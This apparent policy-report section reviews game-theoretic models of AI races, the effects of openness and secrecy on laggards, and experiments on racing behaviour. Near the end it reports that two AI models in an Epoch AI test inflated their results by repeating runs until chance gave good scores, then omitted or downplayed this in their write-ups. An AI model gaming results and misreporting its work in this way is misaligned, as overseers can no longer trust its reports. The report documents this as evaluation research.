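Both models so far treat the players' positions as public, apart from Armstrong and colleagues' variants. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made information their main subject. They kept the trade-off between capability and safety but let luck affect who wins:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × performance lead))

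Performance is capability minus safety, as before. The decisiveness of the race, m, is how reliably the better performer wins. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 5 and 88 per cent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, since cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early stages of research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the goal gets closer. If so, states would become more reckless as they approached a powerful system, when an accident would do the most damage.

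Public knowledge of who is ahead can make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals that discover a wide gap compete less, because the laggard sees that cutting corners is pointless, but rivals that discover they are close cut safety drastically. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

If each state knows only its own capability, those that suspect they are behind take the most risk, even if they are actually ahead. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States was ahead, but it thought it was behind and responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

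Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. The United States rushed to respond and launched its own satellite four months later. Both cases fit the model, but the paper uses them as chosen illustrations, and a missile build-up is only loosely similar to deploying a technology before it is safe. The cases are stronger evidence that beliefs about a rival can drive a race than they are for the size of the effect in the model.

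Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause harm. A country may run several dangerous tests before losing the race, as an AI developer might with experimental systems. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the total risk grows, because losers tend to be less capable and less careful, and because every state has less reason to take precautions that a rival's carelessness could undo. This strengthens the case for worrying about lagging states, including those that would never reach the frontier first.

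The paper also assumes that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, partly because democracies take greater care to avoid casualties in war. If that is right, a democracy racing against an autocracy becomes less careful too. But attitudes to battlefield deaths are weak evidence for a claim about AI accidents, and an autocrat who expected to lose power in a disaster might be very cautious.

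### When the danger comes from the frontier

Three models published in 2026 are about companies and were written with today's AI developers in mind. Two of them assume that only the world's most advanced system is dangerous. This completely changes the laggard's role, because in those models its own system is dangerous only if it overtakes the leader's.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. While either firm is still advancing, the risk of disaster depends only on how far the leader has gone. The risk disappears once both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where one more step adds less to profit, in percentage terms, than it adds in risk.

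Competition leads firms to take a technology further before they stop. In one example, two firms that split the market evenly whatever they do would go no further than about 1.0 on the paper's technology scale. If a better product wins a larger share, they may go as far as 3.5, where the rate of disaster is more than two and a half times as high. Neither firm starts behind, so rivalry between equals is enough to produce this result.

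The outcome is much worse if the firms cannot observe each other well. When news that a rival has stopped arrives too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks the other is probably the kind that never stops. Faster detection usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust a modest improvement can do harm, because each firm then prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

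Two months later, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modeled firms that can slow down, pause and restart. In the model, knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leader gets ahead of that knowledge. In the cautious outcome, the follower always races at full speed, while the leader stops at a chosen distance and waits for either safety research or the follower to catch up. The follower therefore poses no danger in this outcome until it catches up with the leader.

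Whether the leader will wait depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the risk is low, nobody waits, and both firms race forever.
- If it is intermediate, both racing and restraint are stable. Each firm does what it expects of the other.
- If it is high, a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing by both is no longer stable.

In an example with intermediate risk, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only 1.5 per cent less than one that races immediately. That loss is enough to make the leader race, even though both firms would be better off if both held back.

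Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If safety research advances at half the speed of unrestrained AI development, a firm that secretly races for six months builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. Treaty designers have the same worry about a leading power, and it applies equally to a state close behind that wants to take the lead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that start level, any of which can cause a catastrophe. They move from AI that automates programming to AI that beats the best human experts in every field. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule that set one pace for all three in their joint interest would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent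 from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

The laboratories race because each wants the commercial prize for arriving early and counts only a third of the extra danger that its own speed creates. The prize is the stronger reason in most of Gan's calculations. If it went to a laboratory chosen at random, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent even without a rule. The chance also rises with the number of laboratories, from 53 per cent with two to 81 per cent with four or five. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the danger much less than a rule for everyone would, because the others slow only part of the way.

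In Gan's model, publication can slow a race. If every laboratory published every finding immediately, none could get ahead of the others and each would bear the full danger of its own discoveries, so all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. But real publication is late and incomplete, and Gan's calculation leaves out foreign rivals that read the papers and contribute nothing.

Stafford and colleagues are less sure whether openness raises or lowers the risk. Sharing knowledge could bring a hostile laggard level with the leader, so that it no longer needs to gamble, but it could also turn an incapable laggard into a capable one. A leader might avoid the second outcome by sharing some discoveries in exchange for the laggard's promise not to pursue a particular technology, the kind of bargain that *The IAEA Solution* examines.

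### Safer technology can invite bolder use

Making a dangerous technology safer does not always reduce the overall danger, because people may use it more boldly in response. Economists call this risk compensation. It may weaken the case for leaders giving safety research to laggards, which would otherwise seem obvious.

Stafford and colleagues show that this effect can be so strong that making the technology safer raises the overall risk. In their example, enmity is 0.3 and the laggard's technology ends the race half the time. If the newest version has a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states hold off while one is behind, and after a tie they use only the older version. The overall risk is then about 4 per cent. If researchers cut the risk of the newest version to 18 per cent, the states use it when they are tied, and the overall risk rises to about 9 per cent. At 16 per cent,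 both the leader and the laggard use their newest version at every stage, and the overall risk is about 17 per cent.

Safety improvements beyond that point help, because the states are already taking as much risk as they can. The same is true when the states are hostile enough to use their riskiest versions anyway. So the warning about safety research applies mainly to moderately hostile rivals that are still holding back. If a laggard is so hostile that it will gamble regardless, safer technology is better for everyone.

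The paper's real-world example is autonomous weapons, which major military powers had held back from fielding for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement in reliability might persuade them to field the weapons while serious risks remained. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they have reduced the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer.

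Gan finds a milder effect. Making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the laboratories kept the same speed, but they speed up, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. For larger improvements, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pausing, by contrast, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. A leader that stays within the limits of safety knowledge can advance as quickly as that knowledge does, so it gives up less by not racing. The effects seem to differ because a one-off reduction in a particular system's risk makes that system more tempting to use, while steady progress in safety research makes it more worthwhile to wait.

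### The assumptions that decide the answer

The models disagree about laggards mostly because they make different assumptions about who can win and who can cause a disaster.

| Model | Can a laggard win from behind? | Whose system can cause a disaster? | Most dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | The winner's | A hostile rival close behind the leader |
| Stafford and colleagues | Yes, with an inferior system | Either state's | A capable and very hostile laggard |
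| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Yes, with luck | The winner's, or both in one version | A decisive race between rivals that know they are close |
| Fudenberg and Koh (both models) | It can overtake only if the leader slows or stops | The most advanced firm's | Rivals that cannot see or trust each other's restraint |
| Gan | All start level | Every laboratory's | Several laboratories and a large prize for speed |

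If a laggard could never win from behind, it would have no reason to deploy early, and only the leader's behaviour would matter. Stafford and colleagues assume that a laggard's chance of success with a given version of the technology doesn't depend on how far ahead its rival is. That is reasonable for a weapon that works regardless of what the rival has built. It is less convincing for AI that a better AI could detect and defeat, because an inferior system might then gain its owner nothing and still do a lot of damage.

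In a variant of the model where a disaster harms only the state that caused it, instead of both states, a desperate laggard can still gamble because winning is worth just as much to it. But the leader no longer has a reason to stop the laggard from trying.

Stafford and colleagues' model also simplifies effort by assuming that states learn at a constant rate and spend nothing to stay in the race. A real laggard could spend more to catch up safely, or give up. Older work on patent races finds that large gaps discourage followers, which would make distant laggards safer still. If a race ends once one side is too far ahead, Stafford and colleagues expect corner-cutting to peak just before the laggard would give up. They also note that a state exhausted by the expense might deploy early to end the race, but they think this would be rare.

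Finally, these modellers assume that the players know the odds. A government that underestimated the risk of disaster would gamble at a lower level of enmity, and the models give no reason to think a lagging state is more likely than a leading one to make that mistake.

Even with these reservations, in the models where a laggard affects the risk, the dangerous laggard is fairly consistently one close enough to threaten the leader and hostile enough to find losing nearly intolerable. Among today's states, China, a near laggard, could fit that description much better than any distant laggard. But none of the models measures how hostile China is, and in some of them it would fit only if its enmity towards the United States were very high.

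A laggard of this kind can also make the leader reckless. If the leader expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system soon, waiting no longer protects it, because a shared disaster would ruin it too. Stafford and colleagues find that leaders sometimes choose a riskier strategy to end the race first, which they compare to a preventive war. In their example with enmity of 0.95, a leader that waited while the laggard gambled would face a risk of disaster of about 70 per cent. Deploying its older version immediately cuts that risk to 41 per cent.

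Rushing is therefore the safer choice for that leader, even though its own system could cause the disaster. But a government could easily use the same argument to justify rushing when its rival had no plans to rush. Lower enmity would help in either case, and it is one of the few changes that never increases the risk in Stafford and colleagues' model.

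## Theories of how openness helps a late developer

Most race models take the gap between leader and laggard as given, but publication can change it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-authored *Racing to the Precipice*, asked what would happen if developers promptly published all their code, algorithms and scientific insights. He expected developers to become more alike, because with the same algorithms they would differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers could then work close to the frontier, and the leader's margin would shrink.

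A leader that is only slightly ahead cannot pause and stay first. If making a finished system controllable takes another six months, a leader with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would lose its place to a developer that skipped the work. A leader with so small a lead would also struggle to adopt safety measures that make its system slower or less capable.

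Having more developers at the frontier also makes it more likely that at least one is reckless. If each had a 5 per cent chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance of at least one such developer would be 14 per cent among three and 64 per cent among 20. Openness could therefore raise the risk from lagging states, by bringing more of them within reach of a dangerous system, and from the leader, by leaving it less time to be careful. Bostrom also sees a likely benefit, which is that a small group would find it harder to monopolise advanced AI.

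### How much a few missing ideas matter

In a footnote, Bostrom gives a small model of why secrecy favours large research groups, and admits that it is too simple to be realistic. Building the AI takes k key ideas. Each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year, independently of the others. The chance of having a particular idea after y years is:

- for one researcher, p = 1 − e^(−r × y)
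- for a team of n, q = 1 − e^(−r × n × y)

Success requires all k ideas, so the lone researcher succeeds with probability p^k and the team with probability q^k. The team is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed. The table shows the result for a ten-member team when r × y is 0.5.

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher's chance | Team's chance | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 99% | 2.5 times |
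| 3 | 6% | 98% | 16 times |
| 5 | 0.9% | 97% | 102 times |

If somebody publishes four of the five ideas, the lone researcher's chance rises from about 1 per cent to 39 per cent, while the team's hardly changes. The core of the case for restricting publication is that each secret multiplies the difficulty for a weak competitor but hinders a strong one very little.

But the result depends heavily on the difference in size, and Bostrom was comparing large and small groups, not leading and lagging states. If the follower had five researchers and the leader ten, the follower would have a 65 per cent chance of finding all five ideas, and the leader would be only 1.5 times as likely to find them. In this model, secrecy is a serious barrier to a small team but a minor one to a state close behind the leader, such as China, which has large teams. The model leaves out chips, however, which the small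 team probably also lacks.

Secrecy also looks weaker when measured by how long it delays a lone researcher. With r at 0.1 a year, the researcher would need 23 years on average to find five ideas and 10 years to find one. Publishing four of the five raises the chance of success within five years about fortyfold, but cuts the average wait by only a little more than half. Withholding ideas is therefore most useful for getting through a short dangerous period. With five ideas missing, the team is 102 times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed within five years, but only 10 times as likely within ten.

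### Why a published idea may not travel far

The model assumes that anyone can use a published idea at once. In practice, copying takes time and effort, and Bostrom notes that this can give an inventor an effective monopoly for a time, even if the inventor keeps nothing secret. Followers also need absorptive capacity, the ability to use other people's findings, which organisations build by doing their own research. A country with few experienced AI researchers would get much less from a paper than China would.

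A follower may need tacit knowledge that published papers don't contain. This is skill that people gain through practice and can't easily write down, such as a feel for why a large training run is going wrong. It tends to move with people, and Bostrom lists the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle for followers, a leader would protect its position better by keeping its researchers than by withholding their papers.

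Secrecy can slow the leader too. Good researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a secretive laboratory may find it harder to hire them. Laboratories that don't share results also repeat each other's work. But companies may spend less on research if competitors can freely use the results. Bostrom concludes that a general rule in favour of openness could speed up progress or slow it down, but that a single developer choosing to publish more would probably speed it up. Secrecy widens the lag only if it slows the follower more than the leader.

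A laboratory could partly avoid this problem by publishing now and stopping later, since anything it publishes many years before AI becomes dangerous will probably have spread by then anyway. But rivals would know that it could stop, so its openness would do little to assure them that they will share in the benefits. Bostrom sees that assurance as one of the main reasons to favour openness.

### Cheaper training for everyone

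Many published ideas reduce the cost of training, which ties the argument about ideas to the shortage of chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, study how much performance a developer gets for each dollar it spends on training. This efficiency rises when chips become cheaper or when better algorithms need fewer operations, and the rise has two effects:

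- **Access effect.** A given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- **Performance effect.** A given budget buys more performance, so developers who could already afford the old level can go beyond it.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a very large spender, a moderate one and an individual who all want the same new capability. As efficiency improves, the large spender reaches it first, then the moderate one and eventually the individual. By then the large spender has moved on to something better. A laggard can therefore gain access to a dangerous capability without getting any closer to the frontier.

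If spending stays constant, the time a follower needs to reach what the leader can do today is:

years to catch up = log(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ log(yearly gain in follower's efficiency)

A rough calculation shows how much published algorithms could help a follower. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation available per dollar from AI chips doubled about every two years, or grew about 1.4-fold a year. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. With both gains, a follower that spends a tenth as much as the leader would need about 1.6 years to match what the leader can do now. With better chips but no better algorithms, it would need 6.6 years.

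The second figure overstates how much secrecy delays a follower, because the follower does research too. If its own researchers made its algorithms 1.7 times as efficient each year, it would need 2.6 years. Under these assumptions, the leader's secrecy would delay a competent follower by about a year and an incompetent one by about five.

The same reasoning suggests that leading powers and laggards are dangerous at different times. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest spenders' models and then spread. A joint pause by the leaders would therefore become less effective the longer it lasted.

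Leaders might use their better models to defend everyone against weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. This may fail where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biology, where a very capable model might still not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The leader's advantage also shrinks once further improvements stop being useful. If a certain level of AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, it does not matter that the leader's model is better.

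Real developers do not share improvements equally. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues argue that advances at the frontier now spread mainly through leaks, staff changing employers and independent discovery. Releasing a model's weights bypasses these channels, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

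### Restricting research and restricting publication

A government could ban the publication of research or the research itself. A leading state that bans only publication can keep advancing, and its rivals will find it harder to see how far it has got. Such a ban might suit people who mainly fear lagging states, but it could increase the risk from the leading power, because in Fudenberg and Koh's models restraint breaks down when rivals cannot observe each other.

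Article VIII of the draft treaty would restrict the research itself, on the grounds that better algorithms weaken any limit on computing power. But small experiments are hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty would let anyone hold the computing power of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

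Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable show their full benefit only in large training runs. A hidden project could therefore collect many promising ideas and still not know which would work at full scale. A leader's papers are useful to followers partly because they show which ideas survived an expensive test.

Scher guesses that making such research illegal would cut effort on it to 1–10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The reduction would depend on whether governments enforced the law against their own projects. A ban might deter companies and academics but do little to stop a state that had decided to cheat.

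Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the main argument against relying on secrecy. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. A state agency or a rich competitor might steal the weights, copy the model through distillation or use a rival's release. If an actor finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year, then after t years:

extra capability from an open release = usefulness × e^(−λ × t)

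In the paper's baseline, a well-resourced adversary takes 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the model, and ordinary defenders, such as people who maintain software, take 1.43 years. By the third year, an earlier release would have added only 6 per cent of the model's usefulness to what the adversary could expect to have anyway, and 12 per cent to what the defenders could expect. An opportunistic criminal with no other source would have gained nearly all of the model's usefulness from the release.

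Commey assumes these rates rather than measuring them, and does not conclude that release is better. The harm from many new criminals could outweigh the help to defenders. Under this model, though, restricting release would probably delay China less than a poor state with no AI industry, because China could look for substitutes through most of these routes.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that protecting algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than protecting model weights. A leader that stops publishing without improving its security might keep its findings from honest researchers abroad but still lose them to spies.

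### Sharing knowledge to keep the laggard out

*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager marked as preliminary, proposes nearly the opposite policy. The leader shares some of its knowledge, and in return the laggard gives up the race for the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

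The model has two states that do research on AI. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and has a small chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. If it is, the winner gains and the loser suffers in every later period. Research costs money and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

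The leader is then sure to win the race, and the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Either side may break the bargain. A laggard that is close behind may prefer to race because it has a good chance of winning, while a leader that is far ahead may prefer to keep its discoveries because the laggard no longer threatens it. In one worked example, the bargain holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead, but the laggard would defect at a gap of one and the leader would defect at three or more. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

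Whether this effect appears depends on the size of the immediate benefits. If they are small, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept a deal or drop out without one. If they are very large, both states race whatever the gap. Surprisingly, high stakes in the final race can make a deal easier. When Stafford and Trager made losing only a quarter as harmful in the same example, the leader had too little to fear from a race and would not share at any gap.

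A leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But if it pays without sharing its knowledge, it pulls further ahead, until the laggard is too weak to threaten it and the payments can stop. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal. If the leader shares its knowledge, the laggard stays close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Under some of the model's settings, however, only payments work.

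A related idea is for rivals to share the gains from advanced AI after the race ends. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if they split the gains equally, none has an incentive to deploy it early just to beat the others. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share when perhaps nobody could force it to. Sharing before the race ends avoids that problem, but it can speed up progress. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that a broker arrange such deals between laboratories and charge a fee large enough to cover the added risk of catastrophe.

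The knowledge-sharing bargain can hold despite some cheating. Stafford and Trager also consider the case where the leader cannot see the laggard's research at all. Even then, the laggard may have no reason to cheat if the breakthrough is a long way off or accidents would be very damaging.

The bargain has two larger problems. It restrains only the laggard, so it offers nothing to people who think the leading power will build the dangerous system. It also requires knowledge that is valuable to the laggard but of limited help with the forbidden technology. Nuclear power only partly meets that condition, and Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. AI may meet it less well, since basic AI research tends to produce methods that work for many purposes. A leader could offer the use of its finished models instead, but then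 the laggard would fall further behind, as it would if it took money.

### Which developers choose to publish

Restrictions on publication matter only if somebody wants to publish. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model the decision as a race in which each developer cares about its position relative to its best rival. A developer that releases its work gains from outsiders' corrections and improvements, and from a better reputation among potential recruits. Its rivals can use the work as well. It therefore publishes if:

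own gain from publishing > resulting improvement in the best rival's position

Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers who are well behind often have more reason to publish than those in front. Suppose publishing would advance a developer by 5 points. If the developer is far behind and the leader would gain only 2 points from its work, publishing narrows the gap by 3. If the developer is the leader and the runner-up would gain 8 points, publishing cuts its lead by 3.

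This limits what a leader can achieve through secrecy. A distant laggard may get its methods and weights from a near laggard that publishes to catch up, which the leader cannot directly control. The leader's secrecy would then mostly affect the near laggard, the follower best able to work things out for itself.

The model's conclusions depend on its guesses about who gains what, and it leaves out safety and profit, though companies clearly consider profit. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) argues that a firm is most likely to release a model when it owns a significant but not excessive share of the applications that work with it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, since updated) reports that Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark in 2026. OpenAI kept its best models closed and released separate ones with open weights. A leader can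 evidently publish lesser work while withholding the work that keeps it ahead.

### Openness about safety and about capability

Developers can also be open about how to make AI safe, or about what their systems can do, without publishing how to build them. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it does not reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful here because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance, which they can test more objectively. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's work on risk compensation is a reason for some caution, because a partial safety improvement might lead a moderately hostile laggard to use a technology it had been avoiding.

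Openness about capability means disclosing how powerful a system is and what its developer expects to achieve next. Governments could use this information to prepare, and a public that understood the risks might spend more on reducing them. But disclosure also shows rivals where they stand, which Emery-Xu and colleagues found can intensify a close race. An announcement may also encourage followers by proving that a goal is achievable.

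The United States and China are close enough for the harmful effect to be a concern. Stafford and Trager think simple race models exaggerate it, partly because those models assume each side knows exactly what it must do to overtake the other. Nobody yet knows what the most powerful systems will require. In a contest that lasts for years, states also need information about each other to make agreements and to respond when someone breaks them.

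A leader could therefore publish its safety methods, test results and plans while keeping its most efficient training methods secret. Bostrom favours roughly this mixture for the period when AI becomes dangerous. Plan A's total transparency would open the training code too.

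## Experiments on falling behind and on rediscovering unpublished methods

Race models predict what players would do if they knew the odds and calculated correctly, while experiments show how people behave when they have a rival and real money at stake. In earlier experiments on contests, people often took more risk when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize. Few of those contests were like a technology race, in which each risky move speeds a player up and adds to the danger over many rounds.

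### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and paired them to play companies racing each other for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 of them because many of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past moves and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, which gives nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned a few points per round:

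| Moves | Points for each player |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 |
| Both Unsafe | 2 |
| One Safe, one Unsafe | 0.6 for the Safe player, 2.4 for the Unsafe player |

The danger was a "setback" that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one, and their risk depended on how often they had chosen Unsafe:

risk of setback = cap × (Unsafe moves ÷ all moves)

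The cap was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points each with the lowest cap, 27 with the middle one and 7 with the highest. At the two higher caps, players did much better if both always chose Safe. But a single Unsafe move against an opponent who always chose Safe turned a tie into a win, and with a 60 per cent cap it carried a risk of less than 7 per cent.

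Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to be more careful with a cap of 90 per cent than with one of 60 per cent, and a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time under both caps, and their choice of gamble did not predict their Unsafe moves.

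The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The groups also took part at different times, and 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group were South African, against 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the lower risk.

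### Did falling behind make players reckless?

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after their predictions had failed. The analysis covered 2,888 decisions, all from the second round onwards. Such searches are useful, but they turn up more coincidences than tests planned in advance do.

When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next. Each extra step of lead cut the odds by 26 per cent in an analysis that allowed for the player's first move in the game (p = 0.048), and by 21 per cent in one that did not (p = 0.113). The p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if position made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and only the first result meets that threshold, narrowly.

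The effect also depends on the players' most recent moves. Adding up the paper's coefficients gives an estimate for each combination.

| Previous round | Change in odds of Unsafe per extra step ahead, ignoring the first move | Same, allowing for the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −21% | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, opponent Unsafe | −4% | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent Safe | +23% | +19% |
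| Both chose Unsafe | +28% | +23% |

After choosing Unsafe, players who were further ahead were more likely to choose it again, the opposite of the headline finding. Players chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time overall, so both chose Safe in only a minority of rounds. A simpler analysis that does not separate these situations finds that players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though that result isn't significant either.

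The rules of the game make position especially hard to study. Everyone moves at least one step per round, so the gap between two players depends only on their past choices:

lead in steps = 0.5 × (own Unsafe moves − opponent's Unsafe moves)

A player who is behind is one who has been more careful so far. The rules guarantee that winners choose Unsafe more often than losers, so that finding doesn't show how winning affects people. Habitually reckless players also tend to end up in front, which could hide a real tendency for people to gamble when they are behind. Allowing for the first move partly corrects for this, which may be why the effect looks bigger in that version. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start.

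The opponent's last move predicted a player's choice more strongly than position did. If a player had chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. For a player otherwise equally likely to pick either, that would raise the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to about 65 per cent.

Even this result is uncertain, because some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. In the paper's other main analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds by only about a third, with a p-value of 0.057. An opponent's Unsafe move also puts a player who chose Safe half a step further behind, so it's hard to separate retaliation from fear of losing.

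Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population using four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. None of the four depends on who is ahead. The simulation still roughly matched how often people chose Unsafe under each cap, but only with a lot of random behaviour. Copying may therefore explain much of people's behaviour without any special effect of falling behind.

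### What players can tell us about states

The experiment is reasonable evidence that people drop their precautions when a rival does, even when they could lose their winnings by doing so. This matters for leaders as much as for laggards. The result fits Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion that restraint lasts longer when each side can see that the other is holding back.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that a lagging state is more dangerous than a leading one, partly because the game gave a losing player no reason to be careful. Losers could not suffer a setback, and an Unsafe move earned 1.4 points more than a Safe one whatever the opponent did. A player who was certain to lose should therefore have chosen Unsafe in every remaining round. But a state that lost a real AI race could still suffer badly from an accident with its own system, and so could everyone else. The experiment did not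 include a shared disaster, the outcome that most race models are about.

Being behind was also a minor problem in this game. Both players had the same abilities throughout, and a player one step behind could draw level with two Unsafe moves if the opponent stayed Safe. This is a little like two well-equipped laboratories a few weeks apart, but nothing like a distant laggard, which has no frontier model and so cannot close the gap by skipping safety tests.

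The players also could not make an agreement, so none of them could break one. At most, the experiment is evidence about carelessness where there is no treaty. Because the players were strangers playing for £2, it offers little guidance on whether a government would cheat on a treaty it had signed.

Role-playing exercises come closer to the decisions that governments would face. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants play governments and AI companies, and their choices shape how the technology develops. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the game. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain.

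These games can reveal problems that a simple model leaves out, such as a company and its own government wanting different things. But the designers decide how much a lead is worth and how dangerous AI becomes, so a race may result more from the rules than from the players' own choices. Players also know that nobody will suffer if they lose control of a simulated superintelligence. And because the lessons come from facilitators' observations, without a controlled comparison, they can't show whether being behind made a team more likely to defect.

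### Rediscovering a method that others had published

Experiments can also help show whether open research speeds catch-up. Researchers can withhold a published method from a capable person and see how much of its benefit that person achieves without it. If a substitute is easy to find, keeping the method secret would not have slowed a rival much.

The research group Epoch AI ran a test of this kind with AI models in place of people. Epoch AI wanted to see whether AI can automate AI research, but the design is also well suited to studying openness. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Post-training refines a model after it has learned from its main body of data.

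Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method as a baseline and asked each to invent something better. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of AI chip time, equal to about eight days on 16 chips running continuously. Any new technique with gains similar to SDPO's would have counted.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Sol achieved 35 per cent of it on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for that and excluding parts that broke the terms of the task, Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent. Even this gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

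Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. They acknowledged in their own records that this would inflate the result, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol's didn't mention them. A developer relying on such agents would need experienced people to check everything the agents produced.

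Agents without the paper missed at least 85 per cent of the benefit. This makes publication look very valuable, but its value in a race depends on how long a rival would take to find the rest, which a test with a fixed budget cannot measure. A rival with ten times the budget might have succeeded within a month or failed for years.

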